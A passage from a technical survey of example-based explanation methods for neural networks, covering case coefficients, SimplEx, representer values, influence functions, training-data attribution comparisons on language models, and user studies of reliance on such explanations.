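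A Korean group working at about the same time measured similarity between inputs instead. They trained a network, estimated each feature's importance and used these estimates as weights in a nearest-neighbour search. One of their measures sets a feature to zero in each training example and averages the change in the network's output. If zeroing PSA changes the output three times as much as zeroing age, PSA gets three times the weight.

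Those weights are the same for every patient. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) calculated separate weights for each case. They altered the case's features many times, recorded the network's outputs, fitted a linear model to them and used its coefficients as the weights. Their group also suggested showing a past case that is closer to the decision boundary than the new case. If a man with a lower PSA and an earlier-stage tumour than Joe died, his death supports the prediction for Joe more strongly than the death of a man just like Joe would.

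Keane and Kenny call such a pair a *twin system*. The network and the retriever run separately on the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the retriever only explains it, using weights taken from the network. Their survey found 34 papers describing 21 such systems. Fewer than five of all the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped users.

A companion paper, *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019), compares seven ways of extracting the weights. The best was a version of Kenny and Keane's own method, which searches for cases with similar *contributions*. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight, so a feature the model ignores contributes zero for every patient and can't affect the search. For networks, they estimate contributions with feature attribution methods.

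They then measured how often the retrieved cases gave the same class as the network. On seven tabular datasets, ordinary nearest neighbours matched the network 91% of the time on average, and neighbours by contribution matched it 99%. In five image tests, the averages were 85% and 99.6%, respectively.

Two features of the test raise these figures. First, Kenny and Keane removed every training case that the network had misclassified before running the test. With those cases left in, agreement was lower, but the ranking of the methods was almost the same. Second, like Caicedo and colleagues, they compute contributions to the predicted class, so the comparison already uses the prediction. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), this produces neighbours that the network puts in the same class for similar reasons.

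The retriever could agree perfectly with the network and still work differently. In one example, the network misclassifies a 6 as a 0, and the three nearest cases are zeros that look like sixes. These cases make the mistake understandable, but the network never compared the image with them. Kenny and Keane accept that twin systems come closer to justifying a prediction than to revealing how the network made it.

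### Networks that decide by comparison

Other systems make the prediction by comparing the input with past cases. Papernot and McDaniel's neighbour classifier does this, as does the single-branch provenance network, in which Kayyam and colleagues take the class from the retrieved training image. If that network retrieves an image of the wrong class, its prediction is wrong too. In the two-branch version, a separate branch predicts the class, and the retrieved image only accompanies the prediction. Deciding by retrieval can reduce accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 results showed.

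*Prototype networks* compare the input with a limited set of learned examples. Kenny and Keane describe an early design by Li and colleagues that compares whole images and needs an extra network to turn each prototype back into a picture. The design did well on handwritten digits but reportedly failed on CIFAR-10 photographs.

*This Looks Like That*, a 2019 paper by another group that included Li, uses parts of images instead, such as a bird's beak or crest. The network represents a new photograph as a grid of patches, measures how similar each patch is to each learned part, and keeps the highest similarity for each part. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities. If a photograph matches a cardinal's crest at 0.9 and its beak at 0.6, with weights of 2 and 1, these parts add 2.4 to the score for "cardinal". Each learned part corresponds to a patch of a training image, which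 the user can look at.

The matches are the terms of the score, so they show what the last step of the prediction used, which a twin system can't do. But the viewer still has to work out why two patches match. Earlier layers turn the pixels into the representations that the network compares, and nothing in the score forces the matches to agree with human judgement. Kenny and Keane also noted in 2019 that prototype networks were difficult to train and less accurate than standard ones.

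### Case-based decision theory

Economists have a separate theory of how people choose between actions on the basis of past cases. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1995), the value of an action is

U(a) = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + …,

where the sum covers the past cases in which the decision maker took action a. Each s is the similarity of a past case to the present problem, and each u measures how well that case turned out.

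Suppose a doctor treating Joe remembers three patients. The first had surgery, with a similarity to Joe of 0.9 and a result of 4. The second also had surgery, with a similarity of 0.5 and a result of 6. The third had radiotherapy, with a similarity of 0.8 and a result of 7. Surgery is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.6 and radiotherapy is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so the theory predicts that the doctor will choose surgery, although radiotherapy had the best single result. Because the values are sums rather than averages, several acceptable results can outweigh one excellent result.

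An action the doctor has never tried has a value of zero. If positive numbers stand for satisfactory results, the doctor will keep repeating a satisfactory treatment and try something new only after enough bad results. Economists call this *satisficing*.

The similarities can't be negative, because they represent relevance. A past patient who is irrelevant to Joe has a similarity of zero. If the similarity were negative, that patient's bad result from surgery would count in favour of operating on Joe.

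Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) prove that if a person's preferences across different contexts are consistent in certain ways, both the similarities and the values of the results can be derived from those preferences. The theory therefore doesn't require anyone to observe the doctor's thoughts.

### Case coefficients

Yan and colleagues test whether a trained network fits this theory. They treat each training example as a case with a known result, or *return*, for every available action. The network scores each action, and the decision is the highest-scoring action.

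They keep the network's latent representations and fit a new linear model to the returns of each action by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. If the training cases have representations h₁ to h_n, the weights of this model are v = G⁻¹(r₁h₁ + … + r_n h_n). Here r_i is case i's return for the action, and G is a table that holds, for each pair of coordinates, the sum of their products over all cases. The fitted score for a new input is v·h. Collecting the terms for each case gives

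fitted score = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c_n r_n, where c_i = h_i · G⁻¹h.

Each c_i is a *case coefficient*. It depends on the representations but not on the returns, so all the actions share the same coefficients.

The three-point corpus, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (1, 1), shows how case coefficients differ from the corpus weights in SimplEx.

| Test example | Method | A | B | C | Sum | Rebuilt point |
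|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | Corpus weights | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | Case coefficients | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.93 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (1.3, 0.5) | Corpus weights | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | (1.0, 0.5) |
| (1.3, 0.5) | Case coefficients | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 1.20 | (1.3, 0.5) |

If surgery has returns of 3 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C, its fitted score for the example at (1.3, 0.5) is 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.7.

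The case coefficients rebuild this example exactly, even though it lies outside the convex hull of the corpus representations, because they can be negative and don't have to sum to one. An exact match is always possible if the training representations vary in every direction of the latent space.

When there are more cases than dimensions, many sets of coefficients give an exact match. Yan and colleagues prove that their case coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Any other exact set differs from them by a list of numbers that cancel out in the rebuilt point. Because this list is at right angles to the case coefficients, adding it can only increase the sum of squares, by Pythagoras's theorem. For (0.8, 0.6), the sum is 0.347 for the case coefficients and 0.360 for the corpus weights. Keeping the squares small tends to spread the score over many cases, which makes the explanation harder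 to read.

One advantage of case coefficients over corpus weights is that they stay the same under any reversible linear change to the latent space, whereas rescaling a hidden unit can change the corpus weights. Yan and colleagues add a small penalty to the fit in their experiments, so both this invariance and the exact match hold only approximately.

### Negative coefficients

The fitted score has the same form as the value of an action in case-based decision theory, with case coefficients in place of similarities. Yan and colleagues accept the case-based interpretation only if no coefficient is negative.

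They tested this condition on an electricity bidding task in which the network chose between a low, a medium and a high bid. The inputs came from 2017 demand data from PJM, an American grid operator. None of the 250 inputs they examined met the condition. About 44% of the coefficients were negative, and the negative ones for each input added up to −0.88 on average, too large to be rounding errors.

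One possible remedy is to replace the negative coefficients with zeros. Yan and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can change a score, but the limit was typically 54 times the gap between the scores of the top two actions. The real change may be much smaller, but a limit this loose can't guarantee that the choice would stay the same.

The condition is so strict that failing it reveals little about the network. Yan and colleagues also created an artificial task in which a case-based rule with 20 remembered cases generated the returns. The fitted scores correlated with the rule's true values at 0.996, and the contributions of individual training cases matched a similarity-based reference better than influence-style scores did. Yet every input they tested had at least one negative coefficient. The same happened when they replaced the network's representations with raw inputs, random features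 or the output of an untrained network.

With thousands of training cases, some case coefficients are likely to be negative. A linear change to the latent space can make the average squared value the same in every direction, and each coefficient is then proportional to the dot product of the training case and the test example. The coefficients would all be non-negative only if every training case lay within 90 degrees of the test example.

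Even when some case coefficients are negative, a set of non-negative weights may rebuild the same point. In the table, B has a coefficient of −0.1 for the example at (1.3, 0.5), but weights of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for C rebuild that point without B. However, the weighted returns then add up to 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.4 instead of 5.7. The sum is right only if the model's fitted returns, 4 for A and 5 for C, replace the real ones. The bidding result therefore rules out a case-based reading of the least-squares coefficients, but not of every set of weights.

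### When the fitted model and the network agree

Even with negative coefficients, the fitted model may choose the same action as the network. Let ε be the largest difference between their scores for any action. Yan and colleagues prove that both must choose the same action if the fitted model's best action leads the runner-up by more than 2ε. At worst, the network scores that action lower by ε and the runner-up higher by ε, which reduces the lead by 2ε.

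For one bidding input, the fitted scores were 14.06 for the low bid, 6.07 for the medium bid and −2.60 for the high bid. The network's scores were 13.91, 7.35 and −2.36. The largest difference between the two sets is about 1.29, so the low bid's fitted lead of 7.99 could shrink by at most about 2.58 in the network's scores, and the low bid must have the highest score in both.

Yan and colleagues also tested two tasks based on financial decisions. One used census records to choose between three levels of approval, and the other used credit card records to choose whether to reduce, maintain or increase credit.

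| Task | Same action, all inputs | Inputs that met the condition | Same action, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Census records | 98.3% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| Credit card records | 95.3% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

The condition is of limited use for a single decision, because calculating ε requires the network's scores, and those already show which action the network chose.

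The high agreement is also unsurprising, because the network's own last layer is linear and was trained to predict the same returns with the same squared-error loss. Refitting that layer should give similar scores if training had nearly finished. The quality of the representation still matters. In the artificial task, 94% of inputs met the condition with the trained network's representation, compared with 11% with an untrained network's.

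A bigger obstacle to practical use is that the method needs a return for every action in every case. Yan and colleagues constructed these returns for all three tasks, but real records usually show only what happened after the action taken. Such records are enough for Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, because it values each action by the cases in which the decision maker chose it. To use case coefficients for Joe, his doctor would have to estimate how every past patient would have fared under each treatment.

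### The cases behind a choice

A case's contribution to a choice between two actions is its coefficient times the difference between its returns for those actions. A case with a positive coefficient therefore counts against the chosen action if its return for the other action is higher.

For the bidding input above, Yan and colleagues list three cases that support the low bid over the medium one and three that oppose it. All six have positive coefficients. The supporting cases contribute 0.34 in total and the opposing ones −1.05, so a reader who saw only these six would expect the medium bid to win. The more than 13,000 remaining cases contribute 8.70, so the total favors the low bid.

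The leading cases can also change while the choices stay nearly the same. Halfway through training on the artificial task, the fitted model already chose the same action as the network 98.5% of the time, but only about 25 of the 30 cases with the largest coefficients were still in the top 30 at the end. Similarly, when noise was added to the training returns, agreement fell only from 98.8% to 94.5% at the highest noise level, but about a third of the 30 cases with the largest contributions changed.

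Yan and colleagues also compared the bidding network with a separate, explicitly case-based model that averages the returns of the 50 training cases most similar to the input, using non-negative weights that shrink with the distance between the raw inputs. The case-based model chose the same bid as the network for 95.9% of inputs, but the two models' scores for the high bid had a correlation of only 0.112.

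This is possible because a choice depends only on which action scores highest. Two models can score an action very differently and still usually make the same choice, as long as that action rarely scores highest in either model. The low correlation doesn't rule out a closer match from a case-based model that compares the network's representations, since this one compared raw inputs. But it shows that nearly identical choices are weak evidence of similar reasoning.

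### Whether a network is a case-based reasoner

Yan and colleagues conclude that trained networks can preserve a recoverable case structure. This is true only in a weak sense, because the same algebra also splits fitted scores into case contributions for raw inputs and untrained networks. Training does affect how closely the fitted scores match the network's.

A standard neural network isn't a case-based reasoner by Aamodt and Plaza's definition. It doesn't retrieve a past case or adapt an earlier solution when it makes a prediction, and it can't add a case without more training. A prototype network comes closer because it compares each input with stored examples, but it doesn't add new ones as it works.

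Case-based decision theory requires only that choices look as if they came from weighing past cases. A good test is to change the cases. If a similar patient does badly after surgery, a case-based decision maker should value surgery less, and the drop should be larger the more similar the patient is.

Yan and colleagues ran a limited test of this kind on the artificial task. They removed the ten cases that most supported the chosen action and refitted the linear model. The action's lead fell by only about 0.2%, which they could not distinguish from the effect of removing ten random cases. They kept the network's representations fixed, so a full test would also require retraining the network without those cases.

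## Where the methods agree and disagree

Case coefficients, corpus weights and neighbour averages all rebuild a test example's latent representation, h, from the representations of other examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, write nearest-neighbour methods and SimplEx in one common form:

h ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N.

Case coefficients fit this form too. The three methods differ in the conditions they place on the weights.

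The output score for a class is v·h, where v is the last layer's weights for that class and h is the layer's input. Representer values come from the representer theorem, which expresses v, rather than h, as a sum over training examples. Because training produced v, this decomposition needs the training set and its labels. Influence scores estimate a change in the prediction, so they don't reconstruct either vector or the score.

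| Method | What the numbers rebuild | Conditions on the numbers | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour average | h, roughly | Non-negative, sum to one, zero outside the K nearest | No |
| Corpus weights | h, or the nearest point of the corpus hull | Non-negative, sum to one | No |
| Case coefficients | h, exactly if the fit has no penalty | Any sign, smallest possible sum of squares | Only to turn them into a score |
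| Representer values | The output score | Any sign, set by the training errors | Yes |
| Influence scores | Nothing | Any sign, set by the training errors and the curvature of the loss | Yes |

### Every score on the same three points

The three-point corpus has A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (1, 1), and the test example is at (0.8, 0.6). Suppose A and C have the label +1 and B has −1. A linear model without a constant term minimises the sum of squared errors on these three examples plus 0.2 times the squared length of its weights. Its weights are then 1.146 for the first coordinate and −0.521 for the second, so it predicts 0.604 for the test example.

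| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | +1 | −1 | +1 | |
| Model's score | 1.146 | −0.521 | 0.625 | |
| Distance from the test example | 0.632 | 0.894 | 0.447 | |
| Corpus weight | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| Case coefficient | 0.302 | 0.135 | 0.438 | 0.875 |
| Case coefficient × label | 0.302 | −0.135 | 0.438 | 0.604 |
| Representer value | −0.583 | −1.438 | 2.625 | 0.604 |
| Change in prediction after removal and refitting | +0.103 | +0.152 | −0.438 | −0.182 |
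| First-order estimate of that change | +0.044 | +0.065 | −0.164 | −0.055 |

In three of the methods, the shares add up exactly to the prediction of 0.604. The shares are the case coefficients multiplied by the labels in the first method, the corpus weights multiplied by the model's scores in the second, and the representer values in the third. A's share is 0.302 in the first, 0.458 in the second and −0.583 in the third, so an exact sum is no evidence that a particular share is right.

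The removal effects don't add up to the prediction. Removing all three examples would leave a model that predicts 0, a change of −0.604, but the separate changes total only −0.182. The effects don't add up for pairs either. Removing A and B together raises the prediction by 0.032, although their separate effects total 0.255.

The methods also rank the examples differently, though C ranks first or ties for first in every row. A comes second by distance and case coefficient, but B comes second by the size of its representer value and removal effect.

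### Why removing a supporting example raises the prediction

Removing A raises the prediction from 0.604 to 0.707, even though its label of +1 and corpus weight of 0.4 make it look like support for a positive prediction. This happens because the model already overshoots A's label, with a score of 1.146 instead of 1. B and C would fit best with a weight of 2 on the first coordinate and −1 on the second, while A would fit best with a first weight of 1, so A keeps the first weight lower. Without A, that weight rises from 1.146 to 1.341, which raises the prediction because the test example has a large first coordinate.

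For this model, the first-order estimate has a simple form:

estimated change on removal = case coefficient × (model's score − label).

For A, this is 0.302 × 0.146 = 0.044. A representer value is (label − model's score) × (h_i·h)/0.2, which contains the same error with the opposite sign. So if an example's case coefficient and its similarity to the test example are both positive, a negative representer value always means a positive estimate for removal. The sizes still differ, because subtracting A's representer value would give a new prediction of 1.19 instead of 0.707.

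The true change is the estimate divided by one minus the example's *leverage*, which is its case coefficient in its own prediction. A's leverage is 0.573, so the true change for A is 0.044 / 0.427 = 0.103. The estimates here are less than half of the true changes because each of the three examples has high leverage. In a linear model the leverages can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so with 50 dimensions and 35,700 patients they average at most 0.0014. The first-order formula would then be almost exact for a typical patient, but its failures in deep networks have other causes.

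Representer values and removal effects depend on errors, so changing a single label can reverse their signs. If B's label were +1, the distances, corpus weights and case coefficients would stay the same, but C's representer value would fall from 2.625 to −1.75, and removing C would raise the prediction instead of lowering it. This sensitivity is useful to an engineer looking for bad labels, but confusing for a doctor who wants to know whether C is a comparable patient, because nothing about C has changed.

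A's representer value is also sensitive to the penalty. Halving the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 changes that value from −0.58 to −1.85, while the prediction moves only from 0.604 to 0.633 and A's case coefficient only from 0.302 to 0.317.

### Influence scores as weights

Using influence scores as weights can produce a point far from the test example, as the same three training examples show. Reversing the signs of the estimates, so that an example counts positively if removing it lowers the prediction, and scaling them to sum to one gives weights of −0.80 for A, −1.18 for B and 2.98 for C. The weighted sum is the point (2.18, 1.80), which is 1.83 from the test example, about twice as far as the most distant of the three training examples.

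Neighbour averages and SimplEx both produce usable weights, but SimplEx did better on the patient and digit data. When Crabbé and colleagues repeated the comparison with a network that predicts the next value of an artificial time series, SimplEx was again more accurate and more consistent over five runs.

### A reference built from similarity

To compare the other scores with a known answer, Yan and colleagues used their artificial task, in which a case-based rule generated the returns for three actions. The network learned from 500 training cases. For each test input, the reference contribution of a training case is

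(similarity of the case to the input) × (its return for the best action − its return for the runner-up),

where the similarity shrinks with the distance between the raw inputs. They then computed four kinds of score for the same comparison of actions and measured how well each one matched the reference. The results are averages over five training runs, with 96 test inputs in each.

| Score | Correlation with the reference | Overlap of the top 30 cases | Same sign, top 30 cases |
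|---|---|---|---|
| Case contributions | 0.600 | 0.390 | 82.8% |
| Influence functions | −0.023 | 0.124 | 49.8% |
| Representer values | 0.026 | 0.043 | 39.5% |
| Gradient similarity | −0.026 | 0.043 | 60.5% |

The overlap is the number of cases in both lists divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.390 means the lists share about 17 of 30 cases, and 0.043 means they share two or three, which is hardly more than chance. The last two rows mirror each other because, in this setting, the two scores differ only by a negative constant factor.

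The gap is large, but the design of the reference explains much of it. Case contributions and the reference both have the difference in returns as one of their two factors. The other three scores multiply a similarity by the difference in *training errors*, as in the three-point example. The fitted model reproduced the rule's values almost perfectly, so the remaining errors had little to do with the returns. Influence scores would have correlated poorly with this reference even if they had predicted every removal effect exactly. Yan and colleagues accept that the error-based scores don't target what their reference measures.

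The reference also differs from the rule that generated the data, which used 20 hidden cases, because it spreads the contributions over the 500 training cases. All four scores came from the same linear model on frozen representations, so the test compares formulas rather than the full methods, which can take gradients through the whole network.

Other measurements in the same study rank the methods differently. Yan and colleagues took the 30 top-ranked cases for each input and checked whether the action most of them favoured was the one chosen for the input. The two matched for 88.3% of inputs with influence functions, 86.5% with case contributions and 72.9% with the other two methods. In the removal test, deleting the top ten cases by representer value reduced the chosen action's lead by about 1.7%, while deleting the top ten by contribution barely reduced it. With five runs, that difference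 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the method closest to the reference is also the best at finding cases whose removal reduces the lead.

### Comparing methods on networks trained without labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar divide example-based methods into two groups. *Representation-based* methods, such as SimplEx and nearest neighbours, need only the latent representations, while *loss-based* methods, such as influence functions and TracIn, need the loss. The difference matters when a network learns without labels.

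An autoencoder's loss measures how well its decoder restores the images that its encoder has compressed. Developers often keep only the encoder after training, but the loss depends on both parts, so Crabbé and van der Schaar compute the gradients for the encoder's parameters alone. This doesn't work for *contrastive* training, in which the loss compares pairs of examples, because no single example has a loss of its own. Representation-based methods work on all these networks without changes.

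To compare loss-based and representation-based methods, researchers trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, another on heartbeat recordings, and a contrastive network on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each method scored 1,000 training examples for each test example. The researchers checked how often the top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples had the same class as the test example, using labels that the networks had never seen. Every method put examples of that class near the top more often than near the bottom. The representation-based methods usually did better than the loss-based ones.

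This test measures similarity, so it favours methods designed to find similar examples over those designed to find influential ones. Influence functions were also at a practical disadvantage because Crabbé and van der Schaar used smaller sets of examples for them and, to save computation, limited the approximation of the inverse Hessian to 100 steps, though it can take thousands.

Representation-based methods have one advantage regardless of the test. Their scores stay the same when the latent space rotates, whereas loss-based scores on an autoencoder stay the same only if the decoder undoes the rotation.

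A second experiment kept the method fixed and changed the network. Three autoencoders learned different tasks from the same digits: copying the image, removing noise from it or filling in a missing part. A fourth network learned to classify the digits. Crabbé and van der Schaar used nearest neighbours in each network to score 1,000 training images. The correlation between the scores from two autoencoders was 0.10 to 0.12, and between an autoencoder and the classifier, 0.06 to 0.07. Feature attributions from the same four networks were much more strongly correlated, at 0.31 to 0.44.

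The low figures are partly due to the scoring, which gives a zero to every image outside the K nearest, so agreement looks lower when two networks pick different near-copies of the same digit. Still, the same method can give different explanations for different networks, so a fair comparison of methods has to use the same network for all of them.

### Twelve methods on language models

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, ran such a comparison on a large scale. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared 12 methods on 1,000 random documents. The methods belong to four families:

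- *Loss gradients*: three versions of gradient similarity, and influence functions.
- *Internal states*: the last hidden state of the final word fragment, the average over all fragments, and a summary of the attention patterns.
- *Text embeddings*: representations from two outside models built for text search.
- *Word overlap*: three measures of shared words, including BM25.

The measures of agreement between two methods included the rank correlation between their lists of scores and *cross-method predictability*, which used 2,000 random pairs of documents for each test text. For each pair, a simple classifier was given the difference between the first method's scores for the two documents and predicted which document the second method ranked higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

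Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only between methods in the same family. Across families, the only pairings above 0.65 were between word overlap and text embeddings, which both compare texts without using the language model. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. Even within a family, predictability between influence functions and one version of gradient similarity was only 0.56 on a general instruction dataset, 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other tasks.

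The pattern hardly depended on the dataset or the language model. When Schoenegger and Roth fitted a statistical model to the agreement scores, leaving out either factor reduced the explained variance by at most 1.4 percentage points. An earlier comparison on the language model BERT found the same broad pattern but considerably higher rank correlations.

They interpret predictability as a separate, local kind of agreement, because some methods had a high value but almost no rank correlation. Gradient similarity and influence functions were one such pairing. The mathematics doesn't support this reading. The classifier has one input and no constant, so for each test text it can only follow the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy is therefore almost exactly

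(1 + |τ|)/2,

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that the two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A predictability of 0.75 means that |τ| averages 0.5, and 0.65 means 0.3.

The two measures can differ only because predictability ignores the sign of the correlation. If predictability is high while the average rank correlation is near zero or below, the methods must rank the documents in opposite orders for many of the test texts. A difference in conventions may be responsible, since Schoenegger and Roth's formula for influence functions has a minus sign that gradient similarity lacks. Engineers need to know the direction because a reversed list puts the most harmful training texts where the most helpful ones should be.

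Schoenegger and Roth also suggest that agreement on pairs could explain why methods that need little compute often do as well in practical tests as methods that need much more. But agreement on pairs was low between families too. The methods may instead do equally well because several different sets of examples are good enough for a task such as cleaning data.

### How many of the top five match

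Readers of an explanation usually see only the first few examples, so agreement at the top of the list matters most to them. Schoenegger and Roth compared the five nearest documents under four of the methods, using the model Olmo 3. For each pair of methods and each dataset, the table shows the most documents that the two lists of five shared on any single test text.

| Pair of methods | Fact tracing | Maths | Code | Reading | General |
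|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and word overlap | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient and hidden state | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient and text embedding | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Word overlap and hidden state | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Word overlap and text embedding | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hidden state and text embedding | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

These are the most favourable cases, so the typical overlap is lower. Even the best case for gradients and word overlap is close to chance. If both methods picked five documents at random from 1,000 for each of 1,000 test texts, the largest overlap would usually be one document.

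Reading the lists showed some of the reasons the methods disagree. Many training texts share a template, such as an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person, and BM25 often matched texts on this shared wording. Gradients and hidden states more often grouped texts by the behaviour they teach. For instance, some lists mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. Both train the model to give a fixed reply instead of solving a task, but a user who expected texts on similar subjects would find such a list baffling.

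### Choosing a method

The methods disagree mostly because they measure different things, so averaging their rankings of training examples would not measure any of those things better. The methods also differ widely in how much compute they need.

| Question | Method | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which known cases does the network represent as similar? | Nearest neighbours | Any corpus | One pass through the network and a search |
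| Which blend of cases reproduces this representation? | SimplEx | Any corpus | Up to thousands of small steps per test example |
| How do past returns add up to a fitted score? | Case coefficients | A return for every action in every case | Milliseconds or less per test example |
| Which training errors make up the output score? | Representer values | The whole training set, and a refitted last layer | Seconds once, then a fraction of a second |
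| What would change without this example? | Influence functions | The training set, labels and gradients | Minutes per test example in 2018 |
| What would this training run have produced without it? | MAGIC | The full record of the training run | Three to five times the cost of training, per test example |

Yan and colleagues measured 0.013 milliseconds per test input for case coefficients, with 500 cases and 16 latent dimensions. Computation time grows with the number of cases times the number of dimensions, so the prostate cancer network would need about 3 milliseconds. Influence scores took the same time in their test because they also used only a linear model on stored representations. They require much more computation when they cover the parameters of the whole network.

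Nearest neighbours and SimplEx suit Joe's doctor best. SimplEx is worth the extra steps if the doctor wants to know how completely the chosen patients account for Joe's representation. An engineer who plans to delete or correct records needs a removal estimate, and should confirm the important estimates by retraining.

Shortlisting examples with a cheap method and ranking them with an expensive one saves money, but Schoenegger and Roth advise doing this only when both methods belong to the same family. A shortlist of Joe's nearest neighbours could leave out the mislabelled patient who affects his prediction most, and the expensive method would then never rank that patient. For influence functions, a cheaper gradient method would give a safer shortlist, once a check on a small sample shows that both methods rank the examples in the same direction.

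## What people do with example-based explanations

A faithful explanation can still fail to help its reader. Joe's doctor might learn something from Bill and Max, ignore them, or accept a wrong prediction because Bill looks like a good match. Finding out which of these happens requires experiments with people.

### Ten clinicians and one explanation

Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians the explanation of Joe's prediction, with Bill at 66% and Max at 34%. The names were invented, but the explanation used the registry data. The clinicians also saw how much each of Bill's and Max's features contributed to the match. They then rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as the neutral answer.

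| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The values of the weights matter | 6 (1 strongly) | 1 | 3 (1 strongly) |
| Equal weights would lose valuable information | 5 (3 strongly) | 3 | 2 (both strongly) |
| It matters which features make two patients more or less alike | 9 (5 strongly) | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the corpus | 4 (1 strongly) | 1 | 5 (3 strongly) |
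| If Bill had not died of his cancer, Joe's prediction would be in doubt | 6 (2 strongly) | 1 | 3 (2 strongly) |

Only the statement about features got a clear answer. Even if the ten clinicians were a random sample, six agreeing would be compatible with anywhere from about 26% to 88% of all clinicians agreeing. More clinicians opposed choosing the corpus than supported it. Crabbé and colleagues reply that the option has no downside, because a clinician who doesn't want to choose can use a sample of the training data. But the choice of corpus can change how reliable a prediction looks, as it did for the American and British doctors.

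The clinicians only gave opinions, so the survey can't show whether the explanation would improve their decisions. No comparison group saw the prediction alone. All five statements also favoured SimplEx, and people tend to agree with statements researchers give them. The statement about Bill's outcome comes closest to measuring behaviour, but it doesn't show whether clinicians would notice such a patient without prompting, or whether they would doubt the predictions that deserve doubt.

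### Accuracy, trust and reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is how far the model changes what a person does. *Over-reliance* means following the model when it is worse than the person's own judgement, and *under-reliance* means ignoring it when it is better. Researchers measure over-reliance more often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance, lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance and eight that measured under-reliance.

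Examples can make people more accurate overall while worsening their over-reliance on the model. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor accepts 80% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. The doctor is then right about 72 patients, 64 by accepting correct predictions and 8 by rejecting wrong ones. If examples make every prediction more convincing, so that the doctor accepts 90% of the correct ones and 80% of the wrong ones, the total rises to 72 + 4 = 76. But if the model were right about only 40 patients, the same change would lower the total from 56 to 48. An experiment's result can therefore depend on how many wrong predictions the researchers included.

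### Nearest neighbours against heat maps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to decide whether an image classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some users also saw a heat map, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Each user answered 30 scored questions. The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the test images, and half of those were adversarial examples.

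| Shown in addition | Accuracy, everyday photographs | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, users scored 3.6 percentage points higher with nearest neighbours than with the confidence score alone, a difference of about half a standard deviation of the users' scores. On dogs, they scored significantly lower with neighbours, by 4.5 points or about 0.4 standard deviations. All users saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question, so the comparison measures what the *nearest* images add to random ones. Seeing examples at all may have a larger effect.

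Neighbouring images helped people when they showed a mismatch. For example, the classifier labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, but the lorikeets in the nearest images had a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacked. Mismatches were harder to see with dogs, because the nearest images of the wrong breed often looked almost the same as the dog in the photograph.

The mix of images also matters, because users who saw explanations generally accepted more labels, and most labels in this test were wrong. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any of the dog groups. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also calculated the results without adversarial images, weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original data. Users with neighbours then got 82.9% of the dogs right, while users with heat maps or only the confidence score averaged 76.5%. A rule that accepted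 every label with a confidence of at least 50% got 81.1% without human help, less than two points below the best group.

They repeated the test on everyday photographs with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The difference is in the same direction as in the first test, but the sample is very small.

Common automatic scores for heat maps correlated only weakly with users' accuracy, at 0.22 or less. Automatic scores for sets of examples, such as how well the examples rebuild a gradient, also need to be checked against real users.

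### Mistakes that seem less wrong

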